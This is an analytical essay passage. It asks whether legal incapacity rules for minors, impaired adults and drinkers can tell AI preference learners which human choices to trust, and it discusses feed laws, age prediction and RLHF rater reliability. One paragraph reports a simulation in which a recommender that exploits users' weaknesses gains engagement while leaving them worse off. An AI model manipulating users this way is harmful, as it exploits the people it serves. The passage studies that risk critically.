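The legislators were mainly worried about children spending too long on these platforms, not about the accuracy of inferences, but the line they drew works fairly well for an observer who wants to know what the girl wants. She had to decide to follow the astronomy channels, whereas she may have kept watching the crashes because each one started before she had decided to stop. A like falls somewhere in between, since she may press the button to please a friend rather than to ask for more videos like it.

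The parental exception has no such evidential basis. If the girl's father consents to a personalised feed, the platform may use the forty minutes of crash videos, although his consent is no evidence that she enjoyed them. Her eighteenth birthday is no evidence of that either, yet after it the platform can use her late-night scrolling to shape her feed without anyone's permission. She need not have changed her mind, just as a former minor need not have done so to ratify a contract by silence.

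New York's ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published proposed rules in September 2025. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued to block California's law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the restrictions on feeds but blocked a separate rule that would have hidden the number of likes on posts by default. The judges thought that the free-speech question depended on how each company's algorithm works, so NetChoice could not argue it for all its members at once. Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own cases that November.

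The companies' argument depends partly on whether a feed expresses anything beyond its users' apparent tastes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts as protected speech when it reflects the platform's own content standards. The majority did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to what users do. A company might therefore have a weaker constitutional claim if its feed only learns users' preferences than if it also follows an editorial policy.

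### Three ways of setting the weight

Set side by side, the rules differ most in who sets the weight and when.

| | Adults without capacity, England and Wales | Children, UN convention | Minors' feeds, New York and California |
|---|---|---|---|
| How someone enters the class | An assessor finds that she cannot make this decision | She is under 18, in most countries | She is under 18 |
| Weight at the start | No fixed weight and no automatic discount | Some weight for any child who can form a view | None for passive viewing, full weight for explicit requests |
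| What changes the weight | Strength and consistency of the wish, degree of incapacity, effect of overruling her | Age and maturity | A parent's consent or an eighteenth birthday |
| Who sets it | A judge, carer or doctor, for each decision | A judge or other adult, for each decision | The legislature, once for everybody |

Only the feed laws are simple enough for a developer to program more or less as they stand, but that simplicity means ignoring some good evidence. A seventeen-year-old who has watched chess lessons every afternoon for a year has shown a clear interest, yet the platform must disregard it unless she follows a chess channel. Jackson could take account of a year of consistent refusals because he had one patient to consider and could visit him. A platform with millions of young users cannot hold a hearing about each of them, though it could measure consistency far more easily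 than a court can.

The distinction between passive viewing and explicit requests could also apply to adults. A forty-year-old who watches crash videos until two in the morning reveals no more about what he wants than the fourteen-year-old does.

### Guessing who is a minor

A rule that depends on age works only if the system has the user's real age, and many children lie about theirs. Until the end of 2026, California's law as enacted allows a platform to rely on what it actually knows about a user's age. From 1 January 2027, the platform must reasonably determine that a user is not a minor before showing them a personalised feed without a parent's consent.

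Some chatbot companies already estimate age from behaviour. In January 2026 OpenAI began to roll out age prediction in ChatGPT. The company said its model uses the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active and changes in usage over time. If the model estimates that a user is under eighteen, or if the company is unsure, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. An adult wrongly classed as under eighteen can remove the restrictions by submitting a selfie to an identity-checking service. Anthropic, which allows only adults to use its chatbot Claude, said in December 2025 that it was developing a classifier to find subtler signs that a user might be underage.

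These systems decide what a user may see, not how far to trust her choices. If a developer used the same predictions to discount choices, it would wrongly discount those of some adults. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of every 1,000 users are minors, and that the system correctly identifies 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of adults. It would flag 72 minors and 46 adults, so nearly two in five of the people whose choices were discounted would be adults.

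The adults it flagged would also tend to be people who behave like teenagers in the ways the model detects, perhaps because they teach, play video games or stay up late. The system would therefore tend to discount their choices more often than other adults'. The selfie check would help only those who noticed the mistake and were willing to send a photograph of their face to correct it.

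## Is a voidable choice a mistaken choice?

A developer who used incapacity law to decide which choices to discount would be relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The law makes a certain class of choices voidable.
2. It does so because those choices are poor guides to what the chooser wants.
3. The law is right about that.

If all three are true, a preference learner should give those choices less weight. The first is true of most minors' contracts in America, and of some contracts made by people who are mentally impaired or drunk. The other two need more defence, because lawmakers can have other reasons for letting people out of contracts, and lawmakers have sometimes been badly wrong about who chooses well.

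Judges have said things that support the second premise. According to the Law Reform Commission of British Columbia, an English judge held in 1788 that a minor could bind himself only for his own benefit, and gave "want of judgment and capacity" as the reason. But poor judgment in this sense usually means being bad at looking after one's own interests. A twelve-year-old who spends all her birthday money on sweets has judged badly, even though she got exactly what she wanted.

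The commission wrote that the law protects minors "from themselves and from the unscrupulous". We can protect minors from the unscrupulous without assuming that they want the wrong things. If a shop charges a sixteen-year-old twice the normal price for a guitar, it has exploited his ignorance of prices, but he still wants a guitar.

### What "voidable" leaves undecided

The law would be more useful to a preference learner if courts sorted minors' contracts into good and bad ones. Clark's *Handbook Of The Law Of Contracts* describes an early English attempt to do this. A contract was good if the court could say that it benefited the minor, void if the court could say that it harmed him, and voidable if the court could not tell.

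Most courts later stopped sorting minors' contracts and made nearly all of them voidable. Clark approved because a court can rarely rule out that a contract might prove beneficial, so it is better to let the minor decide when he comes of age. On this account, a voidable contract is one that no court has judged to be a mistake.

Good bargains are therefore voidable too. If the seventeen-year-old had paid $9,000 for the truck worth $12,000, he could cancel that purchase as easily as the bad one, and the dealer still could not. If the law treated his purchases as mistakes, there would be little reason for them to stay valid until he cancelled them.

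An American minor can also cancel a purchase before he turns eighteen, while he is still too young to make a binding one. This makes sense as protection, because cancelling usually puts him back roughly where he started. It would be odd if the only concern were whether his choices reveal what he wants, since cancelling is also a choice.

Some minors gain capacity through events that do not improve their judgment. The Irish Law Reform Commission's *Report on Minors' Contracts* (1985) explains that since March 1985 an Irish person who marries before eighteen is no longer a minor. Preston and Crowther note that American adults can sometimes enforce a contract against a minor who is married, in the military or abandoned by her parents. A girl whose parents leave her needs a landlord who is willing to sign a rental agreement with her, even though she is no better at judging one than she was before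 they left.

### Sellers, courts and risk

Another explanation is that the rules are meant to change how the other party behaves. Preston and Crowther write that the infancy doctrine protects minors from their own bad judgment and also removes adults' incentive to deal with them without their parents. The threat of cancellation can discourage a dishonest dealer before any sale to a teenager takes place. That threat could be worth having even if most teenagers chose well, if a few dealers would otherwise do serious harm.

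Discouraging sellers from dealing with minors can harm the minors. Lord Mansfield wrote in 1765 that they would be "excluded from the society of the world" if they could not bind themselves at all. The exception for necessaries reduces this harm, and it would be needed however well or badly minors chose.

Another purpose is to spare courts and minors a detailed inquiry into each case. Preston and Crowther argue that such inquiries favour businesses, which go to court often, over a teenager who goes once. The English Law Commission, which the Irish commission quotes, accepted that refusing to enforce minors' contracts sometimes lets them profit unfairly, but thought that it "also avoids much fruitless litigation".

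The Irish commission gave less weight to certainty when the certain rule was unfair. It proposed that courts decide how much each side has to give back based on factors including the minor's age, mental capacity, general experience and knowledge of that kind of deal. A preference learner would learn much more from judgments under such a scheme than from the minor's age alone.

The rules also place risk on whoever can more easily avoid it. The English commission wrote, "Adults are deemed to know that they deal with minors at their peril." A dealer can ask for proof of age, but may have no practical way to discover that a calm, well-dressed customer has dementia. This could explain why an honest and reasonable mistake usually doesn't protect a dealer against a minor, but in England does protect him against an impaired adult.

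The English commission used similar reasoning to explain why minors are liable for their torts but not for most of their contracts. A woman can choose whether to sell her car to the boy next door, but not whether he throws a stone through her window. The Irish commission doubted that this settled the matter, because people also commit torts against those who chose to deal with them.

The other party's knowledge that a man was drunk is some evidence of how drunk he was, because if a stranger could see it, the man was probably very drunk. But once an observer knows how drunk he was and what terms he accepted, the other party's knowledge adds no evidence about what he wanted.

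Poor choosing alone does not explain where the law draws its lines, either. In *Pervasive Infancy*, Lewis (2020) argues that American adults are now no better placed than children to make most consumer contracts. He cites a study of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies, in which only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. Lewis wants adults to have the same protections as children, but the law still generally holds adults to terms they have never seen.

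His comparison is strongest for the small print. A woman who buys photo-editing software without reading the licence gives good evidence that she wants to edit photos, but almost none that she wants to settle disputes by arbitration. The same would be true if her fifteen-year-old son bought it, although only he could cancel the contract.

### A stage of life

Philosophers have also questioned whether incompetence is the right reason for treating minors differently. Schapiro, in *Childhood and Personhood*, distinguishes the argument that children choose badly from an argument about whether their choices are fully their own. Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, argues that adults may overrule adolescents mainly because adolescents are at the beginning of their lives.

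He starts from the claim that people between about fourteen and eighteen overlap heavily with adults in their ability to reason. He quotes the psychologist David Moshman, who found enormous variation among people over twelve and surprisingly little of it due to age. A standard of competence low enough for nearly all adults to pass is one that most adolescents pass too, and a standard high enough to exclude most adolescents also excludes many adults. Yet parents and schools want to do more for a sixteen-year-old than bring her up to the minimum standard.

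Franklin-Hall tries to solve this by considering a person's control over her life as a whole. If a sixteen-year-old has to wait two years to run her own affairs, and everyone knows she will then be free to, she still has her life to direct. The same restrictions on a forty-year-old would interrupt a career, a marriage and other projects she has already built her life around. A mother may therefore be stricter with her sixteen-year-old than with her twenty-two-year-old, even if she admits the younger one is more mature.

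He would also treat a competent teenager with a very short life expectancy as an adult sooner than her classmates, because she does not have a long adulthood ahead of her. He would do this even though her illness has not improved her judgment.

If Franklin-Hall is right, restrictions on older minors could be justified without the second premise, even if their choices were as reliable as adults'. However, his justification may not be the one legislators had in mind. He also accepts that a parent who overrules a teenager must believe she knows better than the teenager what is good for him, so his account still includes doubts about the teenager's judgment.

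The argument doesn't extend to adults with cognitive impairments. An eighty-year-old who loses control of her money isn't being prepared for a later stage of life when she will get it back. Franklin-Hall thinks we should be very reluctant to overrule such adults, and should help them direct their own lives as far as possible.

Schapiro also argues, as Franklin-Hall describes her view, that adolescents are still "in search of themselves" and try out identities intensely but provisionally. A fifteen-year-old who spends her savings on a drum kit may want it as much as an adult would, yet have no interest in drums a year later. A preference learner built on this view could give her purchase full weight now but reduce that weight over time, sooner than it would for an adult.

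### Free Black people in Georgia

Even when lawmakers did believe that a class of people chose badly, they may have been wrong. Two cases from the Supreme Court of Georgia show how weak such a claim can be as evidence.

Lumpkin's opinion in *Bryan v. Walton* (1853) concerned Joseph Nunez, whom the court treated as a free person of colour. Nunez had inherited enslaved people from his father and given them to Alexander Urquhart. Lumpkin records testimony that Urquhart was Nunez's guardian at the time. The court held that Nunez had no power to make the gift.

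Most of Lumpkin's opinion is about the legal status of free Black people, not how well Nunez could choose. He reasoned that they were not citizens and had only the legal powers that a statute gave them. Near the end he added that a Black man would find equality "impossible" to "exercise wisely for himself or the community", but he offered no evidence about anyone's choices.

Lawyers for Bryan, who wanted the gift upheld, argued that free Black people could give property away unless a statute forbade it. Lumpkin rejected this argument, along with a comparison to minors' contracts. A minor can confirm a contract on coming of age, but Lumpkin held that a free Black person remained a ward for life and could never confirm his acts himself, so they were void.

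Six years later, in *Hargrove v. Webb & Allen* (1859), the same court described the restrictions as being for free Black people's own good. The defendant tried to get out of a contract by arguing that one of the people suing him had one-eighth African ancestry and had made the contract without his guardian's written permission. An 1833 statute forbade anyone to give credit to a free Black person without a guardian's written order. In his opinion, McDonald wrote that the statute protected free Black people from being talked into "contracts of waste and extravagance" by giving them the benefit of a guardian's better judgment. He therefore refused to let a debtor use it against one of them.

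The result was fair to the man who was owed money, much as the ruling in *Hernandez v. Banks* kept a company from exploiting Patricia Speleos's incapacity. But this opinion comes closer to the second premise than the other Georgia opinion does. The court gave poor choices as the reason for the rule, in language a judge could have used about teenagers, and the claim was a racial prejudice. A learner that trusted the stated purpose would have discounted the choices of every free Black person in the state.

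Georgia also made it harder for free Black people to choose well. Lumpkin lists, with "hearty and cordial approval", a fine of $500 for a white person who taught a free Black person to read, and a fine of up to $100 for anyone who employed a free Black person in work that required reading. If a free Black man signed a bad contract because he could not read it, his mistake would have seemed to confirm that free Black people needed guardians. Even an unbiased count of mistakes in Georgia might have shown more among free Black people, partly because of these laws.

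At common law in England, an unmarried woman of thirty could make contracts, but she lost most of that power when she married. Marriage plainly did not damage her judgment. The rule makes more sense as part of a system that gave husbands control of household property, so it was no reason to doubt that a wife who ordered a blue dress wanted one.

Spendthrifts, whose capacity Peru still restricts, are harder to judge. The label usually depends on how someone spends money, so the restriction is close to an outcome test. The label doesn't establish whether a man who gambles away his wages is acting against his own wishes or just cares more about gambling than his family thinks he should.

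### Pit bulls and seventeen-year-olds

A defender of the incapacity rules can admit all this and still argue that a rough category is useful if mistakes are more common inside it than outside. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has defended such generalisations. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) summarises his view that generalising about a group is sometimes appropriate, though many people dislike the idea.

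The article's example is pit bull terriers, which made up only 1 per cent of American dogs but were responsible for 20 of the 28 deaths from dog bites that the Humane Society recorded between 1983 and 1987. On those figures, a pit bull was about 250 times as likely as another dog to kill someone. But if the country had 50 million dogs, only about one pit bull in 25,000 killed anyone in those five years. The breed was very informative about relative risk, but a prediction that a particular pit bull would kill someone would almost certainly have been wrong.

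Minors' purchases need a similar calculation. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 per cent of adults' truck purchases are ones the buyer did not really want, and that the figure for seventeen-year-olds is 20 per cent. Being seventeen would then double the chance of a mistake, but four in five of the purchases would still be good evidence. A learner that ignored them all would lose 80 sound choices for every 20 mistakes it avoided. A legislature might still let every seventeen-year-old cancel, because this protects the twenty and does little harm to the eighty, who can keep their trucks. A learner has no similar reason to ignore all the purchases, since it can give them slightly less weight.

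This is a good reply, but it only works if someone has measured the difference. The consistency experiments suggest that minors' choices shouldn't all be discounted by the same amount, since eleven-year-olds did as well as undergraduates but seven-year-olds did worse. Being a minor should also matter less when there is better evidence, such as a wish that a teenager has repeated for months.

There is also a moral objection. Franklin-Hall points out that liberals would not generally accept race, sex or class as a reason to restrict basic liberties because of a weak correlation. A learner that discounts a choice doesn't take away anyone's legal rights, so the objection is weaker here. But if it discounts a whole group's choices, it has to rely on something else, probably other people's tastes, and members of the group would then get services designed around what others want.

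### Rules that survive reform

The defender can also point out that legislatures abolished the incapacities of wives and free Black people but kept those of minors. A rule that reformers have examined and kept should be more trustworthy than one nobody has questioned.

The English Law Commission considered making minors fully liable on their contracts and wrote that the idea "has only to be stated in order to be rejected immediately". The Irish Law Reform Commission thought this dismissal too hasty, because general rules against pressure and deception would still protect many minors. It rejected the idea anyway, partly because courts might take years to develop clear principles and minors might settle for too little in the meantime. These are sensible reasons to keep the minors' rule, but they are little evidence of how well minors choose.

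Everyone who reviewed the minors' rule had once been a minor, whereas the white judges of Georgia had never been subject to the rules they approved. The survival of the minors' rule is therefore stronger evidence for it, although adults may misremember how well they chose at sixteen. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence. The Irish commission quotes the scholar Michael Kindred, who suggested that few minors' cases reach court partly because the sums are small and the people harmed may be unable to sue.

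Reforms have also changed who can make a binding contract. Ireland lowered the age of majority from twenty-one to eighteen in 1985, and according to *Adulthood in Law and Culture*, American states did the same in the mid-twentieth century. In British Columbia, the age of majority was nineteen in 1976. New South Wales has gone further since 1970 by presuming that a contract binds a minor if it benefits him, unless he was too young to understand its consequences.

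These systems all protect a five-year-old who signs a loan agreement, but they disagree about a nineteen-year-old. A learner could reasonably put more trust in the protection of young children, which survives every reform, than in the age cutoff. *Adulthood in Law and Culture* argues that eighteen does not match how people develop, since they acquire different abilities at different stages, so the exact birthday deserves very little weight.

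### Minors, impaired adults and drinkers

A minor's right to cancel a contract is a fairly good reason to give the choice less weight as evidence when the minor is a young child, but a weak one by the mid-teens. There is independent evidence that small children choose inconsistently, at least among things they do not feel strongly about. A seventeen-year-old's right to cancel may exist more to deter sellers, keep disputes cheap and leave parents in charge a little longer. It is a reason to check how the sale happened, and perhaps to discount the choice slightly if nothing else is known.

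For adults with mental impairments, a learner should look at why a contract was voidable. A finding that a woman could not understand a loan is directly relevant to whether she wanted it, though less so if her capacity was borderline, since assessors often disagree about such cases. It is not a reason to doubt her choice of lunch. Whether the contract was upheld is a much worse guide to what someone wanted. O'Connor's sale of his farmland stood because the buyer had not noticed his impairment.

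The rule for drinkers doesn't cover most of the choices a learner should worry about. Courts are reluctant to release people from contracts they made while drunk, so a contract that a court has cancelled is probably weak evidence that the drinker wanted those terms. But a man who drunkenly orders a sofa online is usually bound by his order. A learner that took this as a sign that the order was reliable would give it too much weight when predicting what furniture he wants.

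## How could a preference learner use the incapacity rules?

A developer could still treat the incapacity rules as clues about which choices to trust less. These clues help only if the system already has some reason to think that choices are evidence of what people want. Nobody can establish that connection just by watching what people do.

### Wanting the opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward is a score for how much he wants each outcome. The planner is whatever turns those wants into acts, including his habits, biases and slips. A learner sees only the acts and has to infer both parts, but many different pairs lead to the same acts. The man who signs the truck loan fits at least four:

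| What he wants | How he turns wants into acts |
|---|---|
| The truck on these terms | He does what gets him what he wants |
| To keep his money | He does the opposite of what would get him what he wants |
| Nothing in particular | He would sign regardless of what he wanted |
| To do whatever he is doing at each moment | He does what gets him what he wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

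Preferring the simplest explanation, which is how scientists often break such ties, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate the planner and the reward. A programmer can turn the true account into its exact opposite by putting one minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner. The two cancel out, so the reversed account is about as simple as the true one. The accounts in the last two rows are probably simpler still, because a realistic account has to include a lot of detail about human error, such as why an irrelevant number seems to sway people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine.

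A system that settled on the reversed account and then tried to help would keep the truck away from a man who wanted it.

Economists have run into a similar problem. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, points out that any pattern of choices, even a perfectly consistent one, fits many unusual explanations that are hard to justify ruling out. In a later article, Bernheim imagines a married couple, both economists, who agree on exactly how people choose. People give each option two scores, drop the options that fall below a threshold on the first, and choose the remaining option that scores highest on the second. The husband thinks the first score measures how much people like an option and the second how eye-catching it is, while his wife thinks the reverse. They would predict the same purchases but disagree about which ones made people better off.

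### Why "minors choose less reliably" is not enough

An incapacity rule could supply an assumption such as "minors choose less reliably than adults", but that assumption settles little. Suppose researchers repeatedly offer people the same two snacks, and each adult picks one of the snacks 88 per cent of the time, while each minor does so 77 per cent of the time. At least three explanations fit these invented figures.

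| Account | Adults get the snack they want | Minors get the snack they want |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards what they want | 88% | 77% |
| Everyone leans away from what they want | 12% | 23% |
| Only minors lean away from what they want | 88% | 23% |

If "less reliably" means that minors' choices are more erratic, the assumption is true in all three rows and so rules none of them out. If it means that minors get what they want less often, the assumption rules out the second row, where they do better than adults. It still allows the third row, where a girl who keeps choosing crisps really wants the apple.

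A more useful assumption is that ordinary adults usually choose what they want, which excludes the second row however we define reliability. To exclude the third row, the learner also has to assume that people's wants don't generally reverse on their eighteenth birthday. Incapacity law seems to depend on both assumptions, since there would be little point in singling out people who choose badly if everyone else chose against their own wishes. But neither assumption is written into the rules. England's Mental Capacity Act does presume that adults have capacity, but that presumption is about who may decide. A developer who copied only the exceptions for minors, dementia and drunkenness would therefore leave out the more important assumption, that ordinary adults usually choose what they want.

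Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare normative assumptions to the labelled examples that programmers use to train a system. They think writing a full list of these assumptions by hand would be prohibitively complex. If a learner starts by assuming that people usually choose what they want, court findings of incapacity could label some of the exceptions. The developer then has to decide how the system should treat a choice labelled this way.

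### Deleting suspect choices

The most drastic option is to ignore choices made by people who lack capacity. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a way for economists to exclude choices. They start with every choice a person makes and count one option as better than another only if he never picks the second when the first is available. Suppose a man decides every Friday afternoon to leave $50 in the bank, and every Friday night decides to spend it on drinks. His choices conflict, so neither option counts as better. Keeping the money counts as better if an economist deletes the night-time choices, and buying the drinks counts as better if she deletes the afternoon ones.

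Bernheim and Rangel therefore want a reason for each deletion. Their main reason is that the person misperceived his options, perhaps because he overlooked something, forgot it or wrongly predicted the consequences. They allow evidence from outside the choices. In one of their examples, a man picks one option when he hears both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that he read the written part in a dark room, we have good reason to trust the choice he made after hearing the description.

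This is close to a functional test of capacity, since both depend on whether the person understood the particular decision. In extreme cases, though, Bernheim and Rangel come closer to a status test. They write that all or most of a person's choices may be suspect, and give Alzheimer's disease, other forms of dementia and severe brain injuries as possible examples. They also say we might regard young children's decisions as "inherently suspect". An economist could then use the choices of similar people whose decision-making is not in doubt as proxies.

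Proxies could go badly wrong in a preference learner. For example, a music player in a care home might ignore the choices of residents with dementia and play what other people their age like. If one of those residents had always hated dance bands and switched them off whenever they came on, the player would never learn this, because it discards the evidence that would correct it. It would also fail to learn from the choices of every other resident with dementia.

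Bernheim and Rangel sensibly suggest labeling doubtful choices as provisionally suspect and checking whether the conclusions change when those choices are put back in. A developer could do this with the woman's music choices. If the player recommends dance bands only when it leaves out her own choices, someone should ask her whether she wants to hear them.

They also consider deleting choices that don't fit a person's overall pattern, but admit that this is hard to define, because any behaviour is coherent if we look at a small enough piece of it. The man's Friday nights are as regular as his Friday afternoons, so an economist can't use coherence alone to decide which choices to delete.

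### Turning down the reliability

A gentler approach is to keep every choice but give some of them less weight. Many learning systems have a number for this, which we can call the reliability parameter. At zero, a person chooses at random. As it rises, he picks the better option more often, and at infinity he always does. In the usual formula, the odds that he picks A over B are *e* raised to a power, which is the parameter multiplied by the value of A minus the value of B.

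Suppose a sober man can either buy a round of drinks (A) or keep his money (B). If the parameter is 1 and he values one option two units more than the other, he picks the one he prefers about 88 per cent of the time. He is then about 7.4 times (*e* squared) as likely to choose A if he prefers A as he is if he prefers B.

Now suppose that drink turns 60 per cent of his choices into coin flips. He then picks A about 65 per cent of the time when he prefers it and 35 per cent of the time when he doesn't, so he is only 1.9 times as likely to choose A if he prefers it as if he doesn't.

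| Share of choices that are random | How much more likely he is to choose A if he prefers it | Probability that he prefers A, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 30% | 3.3 times | 77% |
| 60% | 1.9 times | 65% |

For this pair of options, lowering the parameter from 1 to about 0.6 or 0.3 would have the same effect as the second or third row.

A legal class can contain people who belong in different rows. Suppose half of all seventeen-year-olds choose as reliably as the sober man, while 60 per cent of the other half's choices are random. On average, 30 per cent of the class's choices are random, so a learner that knows only their age uses a ratio of 3.3 for all of them. That is less than half the correct ratio for the reliable ones and nearly twice the correct ratio for the others.

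Developers face the same problem with the people who rate chatbots' answers. *PEBS* (2026) notes that pooling everyone's ratings produces a model of an average rater who matches no actual rater. Giving each rater a separate reliability score helps, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, objects that a single fixed score is still too restrictive, because the same rater may be very reliable on some kinds of question and much less so on others. The Law Commission preferred a functional test for a similar reason.

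### Modelling the bias

Lowering the reliability parameter makes sense if drink adds random errors, but it gives the wrong answer if drink pushes a man towards one choice. Suppose that, instead of making 60 per cent of his choices random, drink makes him buy a round 60 per cent of the time whatever he wants. When he buys one, he is only about 1.5 times as likely to have done so if he prefers buying. When he keeps his money, he is still the full 7.4 times as likely to have done so if he prefers keeping it, because drink never pushes him that way. A learner that discounted both choices equally would give too little weight to his keeping the money, which is the stronger evidence of what he wants.

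A biased person may also usually choose the option he likes less. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an early system that could handle this. In one of their examples, a simulated person goes out to eat three times and ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A learner that allows only for random error infers that he prefers doughnuts. Their system also included the possibility that he set out for the café and gave in to temptation on the way, and it put the probability that he prefers the café at 59 per cent. This is a tentative conclusion, but it is the opposite of the one we would reach by counting visits.

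People seem to reason in a similar way. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people maps of such walks. Earlier trips had suggested that the walker liked the café. Participants rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation when he stopped for doughnuts, and thought he was avoiding temptation when he took a long detour around the doughnut shop.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how much a preference learner's model of human choice matters, using simulated people whose wants and biases they knew. When the learner treated biased people's errors as random, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. It often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

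They also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative. In their driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged into the same gap however much he cared about speed, so his behaviour revealed almost nothing about his tastes. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed instead went off the road to try to overtake. His behaviour gave the learner about half of the information it needed to tell four sets of tastes apart. This only works if the learner already knows that the driver is short-sighted, and with real people it isn't told what their biases are.

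Incapacity law identifies people who may choose badly, but usually not the direction in which they err. Bobby Joe Clardy's case was unusual because his daughter could tell the car dealer that buying sprees were a symptom of his illness. Nobody could say anything as specific about seventeen-year-olds in general. There is reasonable evidence that alcohol pushes people towards immediate rewards, but experiments have produced conflicting results about its effects on risk-taking and generosity.

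A detailed record of people's weaknesses is also dangerous. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that picks one video a day for each user from 1,000 options and tries to get the user to finish it. A version with information about both users' tastes and the tricks they fell for succeeded about 77 per cent of the time, but its users would have been better off doing something else. A version that picked the video each user would like best succeeded only about 46 per cent of the time and left its users better off. These results depend heavily on the simulation's setup, but the worry is realistic. A record of which customers overspend after three drinks could be used to protect them or to take advantage of them, as Stemm did with Timothy Ryan.

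### Is there a rational person inside?

Correcting choices for bias may assume too much about people's underlying preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who try to work out what people would choose if they reasoned perfectly. They argue that this treats each of us as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. If that were right, a learner would only have to remove the shell's distortions to find a complete and consistent set of wants, but nobody has shown that the inner agent exists.

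They describe an experiment in which students who could choose between a coffee mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Others, who received the mug first and could then sell it back, typically valued it at $7.12. It seems irrational for the wording of the offer to matter so much, but we can't tell from that which price is the mistake. There may be no fact about what the mug was worth to these students before someone asked.

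Infante and colleagues also discuss a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. Like the boy who hates his swimming lessons, the child may not know what is good for her. But Infante and colleagues argue that her "wish to eat chocolate is not a mistake". They accept that some choices are fairly clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity.

In his later article, Bernheim proposes a way to identify mistakes without assuming an inner agent. He doubts that people have a complete set of preferences in their heads, and thinks they often work out what they want only when they have to choose. In his sense, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options and would choose differently if she understood them. For example, someone might pick a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas, having forgotten that it contains pears. If she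 would pick the red box of apples after looking inside both, we can tell that her choice was a mistake without knowing anything about her true preferences.

When a person understands the options and still chooses inconsistently, Bernheim would accept the inconsistency. If the price at which she will sell something varies between $3 and $5 depending on how someone asks, we can conclude that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. A preference learner could likewise keep a range of values instead of forcing a single one.

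Bernheim's definition fits some incapacity rules much better than others. A woman with dementia who signs a loan agreement, thinking it is a receipt, has misunderstood her options. Grace Ortelere's case fits less well because she understood her pension choices. Her choice would count as a mistake only if her illness had distorted her view of its consequences. A court can release someone from a choice because she could not act on what she knew, but a learner that disregards the choice for the same reason has to assume more about what she really wanted.

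### Counting one bad evening five times

A learner with the right method and the right numbers can still go wrong if it treats repeated choices as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a man is so drunk tonight that he will agree to every round of drinks, and a 40 per cent chance that he is choosing as he would sober. He then buys five rounds.

If the learner assumes that drink affects each round separately, it raises the ratio for one round, about 1.5, to the fifth power. The unrounded ratio gives about 6.9, or an 87 per cent probability that he likes buying drinks. But all five rounds depend on how drunk he is, which the learner can't observe. The correct ratio is about 1.4, or a probability of 58 per cent. Five rounds are slightly weaker evidence than one, because someone who can't say no would probably also buy many rounds in a row.

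A refusal would make the purchases more convincing. If he turned down one of the five rounds, the learner could rule out that he was agreeing to everything. The other four would then count in full, as very strong evidence that he likes buying drinks. Real drunkenness is less tidy, but the example shows why a perfectly consistent record can be suspicious.

The same thing could happen across many people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful work may change how raters judge chatbots' answers, perhaps by making them prefer more soothing ones. Suppose that 20 per cent of ratings come from people under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the soothing answer. The soothing answer's overall share then rises by 3 points, and hiring more raters will not remove the error.

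Raters who share working conditions may also give a developer less information than the same number of independent raters would. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent raters by dividing the actual number by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*, where *n* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between its members' judgments. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these figures as illustrations. They propose ways to test the idea, but nobody has measured how strongly such raters' judgments are correlated.

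Some labels will inevitably be wrong, because capacity assessors often disagree about borderline cases. If a learner wrongly treats a reliable woman's choices as 60 per cent random, it needs about three matching choices to become as confident as it should have been after one. If it instead treats a woman whose choices really are 60 per cent random as reliable, it becomes too confident. After three matching choices, it will be 99.8 per cent sure of her preference when it should be 87 per cent sure. Wrongly discounting choices only slows the learner down, but it can't learn anything from choices it has deleted, which is a good reason to delete them only when there is strong evidence against them.

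### Learning about the person instead

A system that sees many choices from one person can estimate her reliability directly. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for people who rate chatbots' answers. Its method estimates the right verdict on each pair of answers from the raters' votes, then scores each rater by how well she matches those verdicts. It recalculates the verdicts with more weight on the higher-scoring raters, and repeats the scoring and recalculation until the results settle. It needs no information about anyone's age, health or sobriety.

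In a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, the average score was 0.646, where 1 means a rater always matches the inferred verdict. Most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, so using a single number for everyone would have ignored much of the variation. Huang and colleagues then trained a small language model on the reweighted ratings. It won 46.6 per cent of comparisons against an older OpenAI model on a test of difficult questions, up from 43.7 per cent with ordinary training. Dropping the ratings in which people expressed the least confidence gave 45.2 per cent. In other tests the gains varied, and a few results got slightly worse.

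However, this method measures agreement with other people. If most raters enjoy flattery and one hates it, she will look unreliable even if she knows exactly what she likes. That may not matter to a developer who wants answers that please most people, but it is a serious problem for a system meant to learn what she wants. Treating her as unreliable repeats the mistake of a capacity assessor who treats an odd choice as a failure of reasoning.

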